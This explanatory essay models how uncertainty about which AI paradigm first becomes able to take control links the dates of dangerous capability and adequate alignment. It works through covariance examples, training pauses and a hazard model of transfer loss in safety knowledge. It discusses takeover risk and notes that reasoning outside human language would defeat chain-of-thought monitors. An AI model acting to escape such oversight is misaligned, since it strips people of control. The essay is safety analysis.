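# How uncertainty about the AI paradigm links the timelines of AI safety and dangerous AI capability

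## The two dates and what counts as a paradigm

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It matters most for a possible future system so capable that people could no longer stop or correct it. Researchers in AI safety often describe the years before such a system as a race between companies making AI more capable and people, sometimes in the same companies, looking for ways to align it. They think a great deal depends on who finishes first.

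The *capability date* is when an AI able to take control from humans first exists. The *safety date* is when methods good enough to align that particular AI are ready. If the safety date comes first, developers know how to align the dangerous system by the time they can build it, though they may still neglect to do so. If the capability date comes first, the system exists before anyone has a dependable way to give it the right goals.

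Single dates simplify gradual processes. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and assumes that the risk of it rises smoothly with capability, because more capable models are more likely to have unintended goals and are harder to contain. Protection also grows gradually, as researchers learn more.

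The ability to take control is also more specific than general cleverness. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Each new version easily beats the last, but none of them is going to take over the world. On this view, large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could keep improving at some things without ever acquiring the other abilities that a takeover would need.

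### Why the safety date depends on the kind of AI

Alignment methods are specific to particular kinds of AI, so there is no single date when alignment is ready. Several kinds of AI might one day become dangerous. For each kind *k*, *C*ₖ is the date when an AI of that kind could first take control, and *S*ₖ is the date when methods for aligning that kind are ready. The capability date is the earliest *C*ₖ, and the safety date is the *S*ₖ of that same kind, however much researchers know about the others. A lab might have excellent methods for aligning language models in 2028 and still be years away from the methods it needs if the system that becomes dangerous in 2029 learns in some other way.

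Monitoring a model's *chain of thought* is one example. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can read that text for signs of bad intentions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for machine thought, and suggest that a self-learning system could discover more efficient ones, made of symbols or continuous quantities. A monitor would be unable to read such a system's reasoning.

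Researchers dispute how far the problem extends. The essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. It compares today's LLMs with the hand-written computer opponents in shooting games of the 2000s and the small networks that recognised handwritten digits in the 2010s. Nobody would draw conclusions about LLMs from the algorithms inside those programs, and the essay warns against drawing conclusions about AGI from LLMs in the same way. The comparison is stronger for research on a system's inner workings than for tests that only measure its behaviour, since a tester can run the same test on a very different machine.

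Gan makes the more hopeful assumption that what researchers learn about safety now will keep protecting later, stronger AI models. In Gan's model, this knowledge is a stock of methods for aligning AI models, seeing inside them and testing them. The assumption depends on *transfer*, the extent to which a safety method or finding from one kind of AI still works on another.

### How today's language models learn

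An LLM is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units with a number called a weight on each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, describes how developers set those weights in stages.

Pre-training comes first and uses the most data. Developers give the network billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from across the internet, and have it predict what comes next. After each error, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model, and it has learned a great deal about the world because predicting human writing well requires that knowledge.

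Developers then adjust the base model in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples, such as radiological images for a medical model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries things and receives a numerical reward, and the behaviour that earned the reward becomes more likely. The reward can come from people comparing answers, so that training favours the ones they prefer. It can also come from an automatic check in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right or the code runs. Training of this kind also teaches models to produce long chains of thought.

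After training, the weights mostly stay fixed. Developers release updates, but the model does not rewrite itself as it works through a user's problem.

The mix of these ingredients has been changing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more pre-training. Trial and error therefore contributes more to the capabilities of a 2026 model than to those of a 2022 model, though people call both LLMs.

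### Agents that learn from their own experience

Silver and Sutton want to take that shift much further. They divide the history of AI by the source of its data. In an "era of simulation", programs such as AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves, but this success did not carry over to open-ended problems in the real world. LLMs then brought an "era of human data". Their abilities are far broader, but they depend on what people already know. In the next era, by Silver and Sutton's account, agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

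Such an agent would keep learning from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas an LLM chatbot handles short episodes and carries little from one to the next. It would act on the world directly, through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment, and its rewards would come from measured consequences. Today a human expert may judge a health assistant's advice by reading it, but an experiential health agent would learn from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity over the following months. Silver and Sutton argue that human judgement in advance limits performance, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the judge fails to appreciate.

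The same feature changes the safety problem. If people no longer approve each kind of behaviour before training reinforces it, something else has to keep the agent doing what people want. Silver and Sutton sketch one possibility, in which a second neural network chooses which measurements count as reward. The user's reports of satisfaction adjust that network over time, so a little human feedback guides a lot of autonomous learning. This may work, but it differs from fine-tuning a chatbot on preferred answers.

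Systems between the two types already exist. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by RL, with feedback from a proof-checking program. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton has since founded the company Oak Lab with Javed, a former student, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

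### World models, brain-like systems and hybrids

Other researchers expect the decisive advance to come from something other than a larger LLM or RL alone. Many of them are working on *world models*. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the startup World Labs, calls the phrase "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today" in AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Li uses it for systems that learn the structure of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface or how objects respond to force. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, uses it for something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

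LeCun's design, JEPA, compresses what it observes into a more abstract description and predicts that description rather than every word or pixel. A robot running one version learned to move unfamiliar objects on command, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer. A world model can also support RL rather than replace it, because an agent that can simulate an action before taking it needs less trial and error. Silver and Sutton want their experiential agents to have a world model.

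*Brain-like AGI* is Byrnes's term for a future system that learns continually by principles like the brain's. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the human cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and that it proves a much more powerful method than today's remains to be discovered. Nobody yet knows how the cortex's algorithm works. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, competent behaviour comes entirely from RL in a brain but largely from imitating people in LLMs, a difference that matters for alignment.

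Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Systems built on rules alone have a poor record. In the 1970s, according to Transformer, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers as hundreds of if-then statements. These rules missed whatever the doctors could not put into words. Modern hybrids leave the learning to the network and use symbols for tasks that suit them. In some, an LLM proposes an argument and a proof checker tests it.

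### Where one paradigm ends and another begins

A *paradigm* is a broad way of building AI, which can be defined by how the system learns and what it learns from. People set its limits very differently, and three definitions show how much that choice matters.

Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety assumes for planning purposes that the current paradigm will continue, and defines that paradigm very broadly as learning and search, powered by growing amounts of computation and data. In the podcast episode *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, a co-author of the plan, told the host Daniel Filan what this definition covers. AI developers could abandon the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current LLMs, and still be within the paradigm. They could also replace gradient descent with evolutionary search, which varies many candidate systems and keeps the best.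 Copying a human brain into a computer would fall outside the paradigm, because the new abilities would not come from learning. When Filan asked for a likelier exception, Albanie suggested logical systems built without learning or search, and added that good examples were hard to find.

A 2026 forum post on LLM alignment research uses a narrower definition. It counts a system as an LLM if developers first pre-train it on large amounts of data about the world, including language, then fine-tune it or apply RL, using gradient descent throughout. The definition doesn't require a transformer, but it does require this order of training. An agent that learned to pursue goals before it acquired a broad picture of the world would not count, nor would an otherwise ordinary LLM that gained most of its abilities by updating a memory after training.

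Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) treats AI methods as a family tree instead of drawing a line between paradigms. The tree runs from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning (networks of many layers) around 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to chatbots and chain of thought. The useful question is then how recent an ancestor AGI and LLMs will share. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. LeCun's position implies a split after deep learning and before LLMs, while the critic Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander uses the tree to estimate how soon a new branch might appear.

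The definitions sort the same candidates differently:

| Possible first dangerous AI | Learning and search (Google DeepMind) | Broad pre-training first, by gradient descent (forum post) | Latest ancestor shared with LLMs (Alexander's tree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with a successor to the transformer | Inside | Inside | Deep learning |
| LLM that gains most abilities by updating a memory | Inside | Outside | Recent LLMs |
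| Deep network that learns mainly by RL from its own experience | Inside | Outside | Deep learning |
| Neural network produced by evolutionary search | Inside | Outside | Neural networks or deep learning |
| Brain-like AGI | Inside, as a learning system | Outside | Neural networks or deep learning |
| Copy of a human brain | Outside | Outside | None among AI methods |

Some of these placements follow only from the wording of the definitions, and real systems will be harder to classify. A lab could add new kinds of layer to a transformer one at a time and phase out the old ones, with no obvious point at which the model stopped being a transformer.

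Much apparent disagreement about paradigm shifts comes from these choices. To use invented figures, two forecasters might both see a 50 percent chance that the first dangerous AI fits the forum post's definition, a 45 percent chance that it is some other product of learning and search, which only DeepMind's definition covers, and a 5 percent chance that it is neither. The forecaster who uses the forum post's definition would then put the chance of a paradigm shift at 50 percent, while the one who uses DeepMind's would put it at 5 percent. Anything outside DeepMind's wider definition is also outside the forum post's narrower one, so narrowing the definition can raise the estimated chance of a shift but cannot lower it.

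It also makes the average shift milder. The 50 percent figure covers cases like an LLM with an unusual memory, on which most existing safety methods might still work. The 5 percent figure covers only systems that share little with today's, and a method that acts through training has no obvious use on a machine that wasn't trained. Filan suggested to Albanie that, for planning, a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more lines of research.

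A wide definition can wrongly suggest that every system it covers will be familiar. Brain-like AGI would count as learning and search, yet Byrnes expects it to be far harder to align than any LLM and objects to people who call it "just" another variety of machine learning. Albanie made a similar concession about a hypothetical agent that reasons by strict probability and improves with more computation. Such an agent might not break DeepMind's assumption, but Albanie thought it would force the company to heavily revisit parts of its plan. Filan replied that much research on overseeing AI grew out of similar probabilistic models, so some of it might fit. How much safety work would transfer depends on which features of the system each method relies on, rather than on whether the system meets the definition.

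As of December 2026, the strongest public AI systems are LLMs, which often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect. If nobody knows whether LLMs or another kind of AI system will first be able to take control, how does that uncertainty affect both the capability date and the safety date, and how much of today's safety work will still be useful once we know?

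## How one unknown ties the two dates together

The first people to put numbers on the race between AI capability and safety treated the two dates as independent, which left out the connection that the paradigm creates between them.

### Early models with independent dates

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard. When they tried to do the same for alignment, they found that very few of them had ever thought about when it would be solved. Those who gave a date ended up at 2037. A forum post about the meeting modeled the alignment date as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of ten years. For the date of AGI, it used a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. In repeated random draws from the two distributions, alignment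 came first 58.73 percent of the time.

The decimals give a false impression of precision. The safety date rested on a few guesses, and the bell curve implies about a 7 percent chance that somebody had solved alignment before the meeting took place. More fundamentally, a commenter objected that the two dates were very unlikely to be independent. AI might help with alignment research, for example, and new ways of looking at AGI might suggest new ways to align it. The writers accepted that many such effects were possible and said they had meant the calculation only as an illustration.

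Another approach is to ask forecasters directly which event will come first, so that they can account for any connection between the dates themselves. In Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, 212 forecasters gave a median probability of 1 percent, and a mean of 4.5 percent, that people would solve the control problem before "weak" AGI existed. According to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, the control problem includes alignment and other approaches, such as constraining what an AI can do. Dependence between the dates is unlikely to explain the drop from 59 percent to 1 percent. The Metaculus forecasters probably expected safety to take much longer, or AGI to come much sooner, than the London group did.

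A more elaborate model appeared in an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The best-known earlier estimate of AI risk multiplied the probabilities of several steps, from people building a powerful AI to that AI disempowering humanity, and did not account for time. The essay instead modeled a race in which an AI catastrophe would occur only if it came before anyone solved alignment and before an unrelated disaster, such as a pandemic. In the author's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, the median date was between 2054 and 2057 for an AI catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment.

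If those medians were certain, alignment would always arrive slightly after dangerous AI capability. But the answers varied widely, and alignment came first in some of the thousands of simulations. The estimated risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent, partly because another disaster happened first in some simulations.

The race model let both dates vary but did not connect them. It drew each date at random from the pool of survey answers, so it could combine one person's date for catastrophe with another person's date for alignment. If a respondent expected both to come late because both depended on a kind of AI that nobody had invented yet, the sampling would separate those two answers and lose the link between them.

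In *Dissolving AI Risk*, a sister essay that uses the same sampling method, Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Bates gives the example that if copying a whole human brain turns out to be the best route to AGI, that paradigm affects how likely people are to build AGI and may also make alignment easy, since the copy would already have human values. A model that samples the likelihood of AGI and the difficulty of alignment separately cannot represent this link.

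A check in the online discussion of Bates's essay gives a rough idea of how much ignoring correlations can distort an estimate. The average estimated risk was about 17.3 percent when each respondent's own answers stayed together. It was about 9.6 percent, more than 40 percent lower, when the sampling mixed answers from different respondents. Missing answers may account for part of the difference, and the correlations here are between people's opinions about probabilities, not between dates.

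The dates in these models are also out of date. In early 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project moved one of its forecasters' median dates for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. At that milestone, an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. An AI could reach it without being able to take control of the world, but a mid-2028 median is hard to reconcile with a median catastrophe date in the 2050s unless progress slows a great deal afterwards.

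### The covariance of the two dates

*Covariance* measures how much two uncertain quantities move together. It is positive if late capability dates tend to come with late safety dates, and negative if they tend to come with early ones. *Correlation* is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

The paradigm can create a correlation between the two dates by acting as a *common cause*, a factor that influences two others and so makes them correlated even though neither causes the other. For example, a cold spring delays both apple blossom and strawberries, but the late blossom doesn't delay the strawberries.

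Let *K* be the paradigm that produces the first AI able to take control, *C* the capability date and *S* the safety date for that paradigm. A standard result called the law of total covariance splits their covariance into two parts:

Cov(*C*, *S*) = E[Cov(*C*, *S* | *K*)] + Cov(E[*C* | *K*], E[*S* | *K*])

E means an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The term E[Cov(*C*, *S* | *K*)] is the average covariance within paradigms. It captures whatever would still link the dates if everybody knew which paradigm would lead to dangerous AI, such as a chip shortage that slowed all AI research. The term Cov(E[*C* | *K*], E[*S* | *K*]) is the covariance between the two average dates across paradigms. It is positive if the paradigms that would take longer to become dangerous would also take longer to align.

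If there are only two candidate paradigms, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the between-paradigm term equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between their average capability dates times the difference between their average safety dates. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the two are equally likely and shrinks to zero when one is certain. A researcher who is sure that LLMs will become dangerous first therefore has no reason, on this account, to connect the two dates. Another researcher could agree about how long every kind of AI would take to build and align, but find the dates strongly correlated because they are unsure which kind will become dangerous first.

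### A worked example

All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose LLMs have a 60 percent chance of being the first AI able to take control. If they are, the capability date is on average 5 years away and the safety date 7. A new paradigm has the remaining 40 percent, with averages of 15 and 20 years. Within each paradigm, the dates follow independent bell curves, with a standard deviation of 3 years for capability and 4 for safety. (The curves put some probability on dates in the past, which we can read as "almost immediately".)

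The new paradigm's average capability date is 10 years later than that of LLMs, and its average safety date is 13 years later. The covariance is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 × 10 × 13 = 31.2. The overall variance of each date includes both the variation within paradigms and the difference between them, so it is 9 + 0.24 × 10² = 33 for capability and 16 + 0.24 × 13² = 56.6 for safety. Dividing 31.2 by the square root of 33 × 56.6 gives a correlation of 0.72, which comes entirely from not knowing the paradigm.

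We can calculate the chance that safety comes first separately for each paradigm. In both cases, the gap between the dates has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 years. If LLMs are the dangerous system, safety is 2 years behind on average but comes first 34 percent of the time. If the dangerous system is a new paradigm, safety is 5 years behind on average and comes first 16 percent of the time. Weighting these chances by 60 and 40 percent gives 27 percent overall.

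Now suppose a forecaster keeps the same overall distribution for each date but draws the two dates independently, as the early models did. The chance that safety comes first rises to 38 percent. Most of that comes from draws that combine the new paradigm's late capability date with the LLMs' early safety date. These make up 24 percent of all draws, and safety comes first in 95 percent of them. But under the example's own assumptions, these successes could not happen. Researchers learn to align LLMs in about 7 years, but the system that becomes dangerous after about 15 years is quite different, and the LLM methods would not work on it.

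Changing the new paradigm's dates changes both the correlation and the chance. If work on LLMs transfers well, methods for aligning the new paradigm might be ready after 9 years on average instead of 20. Or the new paradigm might arrive sooner than expected, after 3 years, but still take 20 years to align.

| New paradigm's average dates (capability, safety) | Correlation | Chance that safety comes first | Same chance with independent dates |
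|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 20 years | 0.72 | 27% | 38% |
| 15 and 9 years (good transfer) | 0.20 | 56% | 54% |
| 3 and 20 years (early arrival) | −0.26 | 21% | 18% |

If the new paradigm arrives early, the correlation between the two dates is negative, because the system that comes sooner takes longer to align. If safety knowledge transferred only partly, or were lost gradually, the new paradigm's safety date would fall between 9 and 20 years.

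Ignoring the correlation makes the forecast too optimistic in the original example and slightly too pessimistic in the other two. Positive correlation narrows the spread of the gap between the two dates, which makes the side that is behind on average less likely to come first. In the original example, safety is 3.2 years behind on average. The standard deviation of the gap is 5.2 years with the correlation and would be 9.5 without it, so ignoring the correlation overstates safety's chance of coming first. With good transfer, safety is ahead by a little over a year on average, so the narrower spread helps it. With early arrival, safety is 8 years behind, and the negative correlation widens the spread, which makes safety slightly more likely to come first.

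The correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to whether safety or dangerous capability is likely to come first. Suppose extra funding brought both safety dates forward by 3 years, to 4 years for LLMs and 17 for the new paradigm. The correlation would stay at 0.72, because the difference between the paradigms would not change, but the chance that safety comes first would rise from 27 to 49 percent. The gap between capability and safety *within* each paradigm matters more. A forecaster who estimates that gap for every plausible paradigm and weights the results by how likely each paradigm is has already accounted for the paradigm's full effect on the correlation.

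### Waiting for dangerous AI and delaying it

Learning that dangerous AI will arrive late is very different from delaying it. A late capability date isn't necessarily good for safety, even though it gives researchers more time.

Suppose ten years pass and no AI is able to take control. In the worked example, LLMs had a 5 percent chance of taking this long, and a new paradigm had a 95 percent chance. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on evidence, raises the probability of the new paradigm from 40 percent to (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05), or 93 percent. The rise would be gradual, reaching 57 percent after 5 years without such an AI and 81 percent after 8 years.

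When extra time comes by luck, the old safety work therefore usually counts for less. After the ten years, safety would have about an 85 percent chance of coming first if LLMs did turn out to be the dangerous system, but that is unlikely by then. In the new-paradigm case, the chance is only 17 percent. Overall, the chance of safety coming first falls from 27 to 21 percent over the ten years. Someone using the independent model would instead have raised their estimate from 38 to 63 percent, with no good reason for the added confidence.

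This result depends heavily on transfer. With good transfer, the same ten years of waiting raise the chance that safety comes first from 56 to 90 percent, even though the new paradigm is just as likely as before to be the dangerous one. So people who agree that a late date would be evidence for a new paradigm can still disagree about whether to welcome it.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. If that happens soon, superintelligence is especially likely to come from the current paradigm. That paradigm may be unusually safe because its models learn from human text and so get a deep understanding of human values, which an AI trained from scratch to win strategy games would not start with. Forethought nevertheless thinks it quite likely that the overall risk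 is lower on longer timelines, because society would have more safety researchers, money and knowledge, and the final stage of AI progress would probably be slower.

Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, at 10 to 25 percent a year. If that continued for ten years, the community would be between 2.6 and 9.3 times its present size. That would be a large advantage if the new people could build on what their predecessors had learned. If most of that knowledge applied only to LLMs, the field would be bigger but might still be well behind AI capabilities as dangerous AI approached.

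Forecasts of risk by arrival date can have the same ambiguity. One forum commenter gave a 65 percent chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived before 2025, falling step by step to 45 percent if it arrived after 2060. These probabilities are *conditional* on an arrival date, so they combine the benefit of extra research time with what we could infer from the date about the kind of AI. They do not measure how much the risk would fall if governments delayed AGI by several decades.

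A deliberate delay has a different effect. Suppose governments make every route to dangerous AI take five years longer, without changing the safety dates or how likely each paradigm is. For LLMs, dangerous AI then arrives in 10 years on average and safety in 7, and safety comes first 73 percent of the time. For the new paradigm, both averages become 20 years, so the chance is 50 percent. The overall chance that safety comes first rises from 27 to 64 percent. If people know that policy caused the delay, the extra years without dangerous AI also give them no evidence that LLMs have failed.

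A similar test of the race model fixed the invention of AI at either 2024 or 2070 and left the alignment dates unchanged. The later date roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control AI. Some people now want a real delay on this scale. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring AI labs to be more transparent and spreading power over more companies and countries.

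In practice, though, a delay can easily change the paradigm or the safety date, and it may not apply to every company. In late 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. A delay at one company postpones the capability date only if that company would have been first, and then by no more than its lead over the next company. Even if every company in the world had paused for the same six weeks, the chance that safety comes first in the worked example would have risen by less than one percentage point.

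A pause aimed at one paradigm could speed up another. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes argues that a pause on unprecedentedly large training runs would probably be good if LLMs are the route to transformative AI, and probably counterproductive if the route is something very different. On the second view, the bottleneck is better algorithms, which would need no more computation than was used for GPT-4, and perhaps much less. A limit on large runs would then not restrict the dangerous research. It might even speed it up by making it cheaper to reach the cutting edge, so that more researchers could compete on algorithms. But lower profits for AI companies might slow it by leaving less money for research.

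The worked example gives some idea of when such a pause would backfire. Suppose the pause delays dangerous LLMs by 5 years, brings the new paradigm forward by 3, from 15 years to 12, and doesn't change how likely each paradigm is to be the dangerous one. The chance that safety comes first then rises from 34 to 73 percent if LLMs are the dangerous system, and falls from 16 to 5 percent if the new paradigm is. Someone who gives LLMs a 60 percent chance should support the pause, because it raises the overall figure from 27 to 46 percent. Someone who gives them only 10 percent should oppose it, because it lowers the figure from 18 to 12 percent. These two people could agree about every effect of the pause and still want opposite policies. The pause improves the overall chance only if the probability of LLMs is above about 21 percent. A pause might also make the new paradigm more likely to win,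 which would raise that threshold.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. If it worked, it would come closer to delaying every route equally, as the example assumes. But inspectors would have to recognise dangerous research on a kind of AI that might not exist yet, which is much harder than looking for very large computing clusters.

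A delay may also steer companies towards systems they already know how to check. As part of its recent changes, Anthropic is assessing how safe an important new algorithm is, and how easy it is to monitor, before using it in training. If many companies did this, LLMs might become more likely to reach the danger point before a less familiar system does. In the worked example, steering alone would do little. Raising the probability that LLMs get there first from 60 to 80 percent, without moving any dates, would raise the chance that safety comes first only from 27 to 31 percent, because safety is behind dangerous capability for LLMs too.

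Delaying capability could also delay safety, since some safety research needs the newest models. If each year of delay to capability delayed safety by six months, the five-year delay would raise the chance that safety comes first to 45 percent, not 64. If safety were delayed by the full five years, the chance would not change.

Timing affects how much safety work a delay makes possible. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that extra time is most valuable late in AI development, when models are capable enough to help with alignment and governance. A fixed limit on computing power for AI research would provide most of its extra time earlier, when capabilities are still fairly low. The paper favours rules tied to the risk at each stage, so that companies slow down most when the danger is greatest. But these rules would depend on outside assessors judging accurately under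 pressure from the companies.

### Other common causes

Even if everybody knew the paradigm, other factors would connect the two dates. The covariance formula includes them in the within-paradigm term, which was zero in the worked example. The most obvious factor is computing power, which companies use to make models more capable and safety researchers need for experiments and for running systems that monitor other models. If chips become cheaper or more plentiful, both dates may come sooner.

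If shared factors gave the two dates a correlation of 0.5 within each paradigm, the chance that safety arrives before dangerous capability in the original example would fall from 27 to 21 percent. Safety arrives later on average under both paradigms, so a stronger correlation between the dates makes safety less likely to arrive first.

The total amount of computing power and its division affect the two dates differently. AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for other research and training, so it should make the capability date later and may bring the safety date forward. However, AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, as much as if the companies used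 another 5 percent of their computing power for other research and training. This would be a direct effect of safety work on the capability date, not a common cause of both dates.

Researchers are another shared resource, since a good one can often work on either problem, and a growing supply of them could speed up both. Moving researchers from one problem to the other makes one date earlier and the other later. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur. If companies differed mostly in how they divided their staff, the within-paradigm correlation between the dates would be negative. With a correlation of −0.5, the chance that safety comes first in the example would be 30 percent.

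AI that does research could make both dates much earlier, but not necessarily by the same amount. Improving a score on a capability test may be much easier for an AI than finding out whether another AI's goals are safe, because a computer can check the score. Such AI could also help invent the new paradigm. According to Astral Codex Ten, the growing number of AI researchers, and later AI's own contributions, should make the next big advance come sooner than a simple historical rule of thumb would suggest.

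The difficulty of AI research also affects both dates, though less obviously. Forethought points out that if each improvement is hard or expensive, dangerous AI will probably arrive later and the final increase in capability will also be slower. Researchers would then have more time to use weaker, trusted models to monitor and test stronger ones. In this respect, a late date caused by difficult research would be better news than an equally late date caused by the arrival of a new paradigm.

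Most of these factors have gradual effects. If computing power or the number of researchers grows by 10 percent, existing safety methods still apply because the kind of AI is the same. If the paradigm changes, a different safety date becomes the relevant one, and it can be many years earlier or later. People can also observe the other factors and partly control them. A company knows how many chips and researchers it has and can assign more of them to safety. But it may not learn which paradigm it should have prepared for until an unfamiliar system begins to outperform its own.

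## What a partial loss of safety knowledge does to the race

The two-paradigm example assumed how long safety work would take after a paradigm change. To estimate the setback, we need to know how much protection the surviving knowledge would give and how long researchers would take to replace the rest. Gan's model relates these two quantities. Its main version assumes that all the knowledge transfers, but Gan also analyzes what happens if some of it stops working along the way.

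### How the model works

Gan follows one AI company through a short period of very fast progress. The period starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's software engineers, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research.

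The *hazard* is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. Part of it comes from running the current AI model, which has more chances to act against people the longer they use it. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both parts in the same proportion:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly danger of running a model at the current capability, *k* is the danger of each unit of added capability, and *v* is how fast capability rises. *S* is safety knowledge, measured by the protection it gives. Each additional 0.69 of *S* halves the hazard, so an *S* of 4.05 divides it by about 57.

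The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the hazard summed over the whole period. A slower company runs each dangerous model for more months and still has to take every step in capability, so the main benefit of going slowly is the extra time to learn.

The stock of knowledge changes as follows:

monthly change in *S* = learning − *d* × *v* × *S*

The company normally uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and gains 0.086 of *S* a month, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Returns diminish, so if the company used all its computing power for safety, 20 times the normal amount, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast, or 0.236 a month.

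The number *d* is the *transfer loss*. When capability rises by Δ*F*, a fraction e^(−*d* × Δ*F*) of the existing knowledge survives. If *d* is 0, all of it survives. If *d* is 0.69, half of what the company knows at the start and 71 percent of what it learns halfway up the capability scale still protect the final model. Only rising capability makes knowledge obsolete, so the company loses none of it during a pause.

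Because *S* is an exponent, losing half of it can more than double the hazard. Knowledge that used to divide the hazard by 100 would now divide it by only 10, making the hazard ten times as large.

### How transfer loss changes the value of a pause

At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Progress is slow at first, and the company covers the upper half of the capability scale in the last three months, which contain three quarters of the danger. Three months of safety research at the normal rate would cut the hazard by only about 23 percent, so most of the protection has to come from earlier work.

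Suppose the company stops capability research for the first 12 months and uses that computing power for safety research. Its safety knowledge grows about twice as fast as usual, and by the end of the year the extra knowledge is enough to divide the hazard by 9. If all the knowledge transfers, the risk of catastrophe falls by 60.2 percentage points, from 75 to 15 percent. If only half survives to the end of the period, the risk falls by 44.4 points, to 31 percent. The pause keeps about three quarters of its benefit, partly because the knowledge fades gradually and still protects models built before the end of the period.

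This comparison understates how much poor transfer raises the risk. In each case, Gan rescales the underlying dangers so that full speed carries a 75 percent risk, which isolates the value of the pause. But poor transfer would also weaken the safety work the company does without a pause. A rough calculation from Gan's equations, with the original dangers unchanged, gives a risk of about 87 percent at full speed and 42 percent with the pause.

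Gan also asks when the pause should start. Stronger AI models might make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained later has less time to become obsolete.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Knowledge that survives the period | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
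| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Delaying the pause makes a real difference only if late research is more productive and early knowledge also fades. By month 9.2, the company has covered about 18 percent of the capability scale and passed about 6 percent of the danger. Gan's formulas imply that pausing then would leave 39 percent more usable knowledge at the end than pausing at the start.

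The gain is still only 3 points. If the company waited until month 9.2, but all knowledge turned out to transfer and late research was no more productive than early research, it would lose about 9 points compared with pausing at once. So a company that doesn't know how well its safety work will transfer has a good reason to start early, at least if the loss of knowledge is gradual.

Some policies depend more on transfer than others. Gan tests a cap on the monthly hazard, under which the company slows down whenever it would exceed the limit. The cap lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10.5 points with full transfer but raises it by 1.9 points with half transfer, because the company then slows down late and spends longer running models that are already dangerous. Requiring the company to reserve minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers works better, lowering the risk by 58.6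 points with full transfer and 47.2 with half.

### Where the numbers come from

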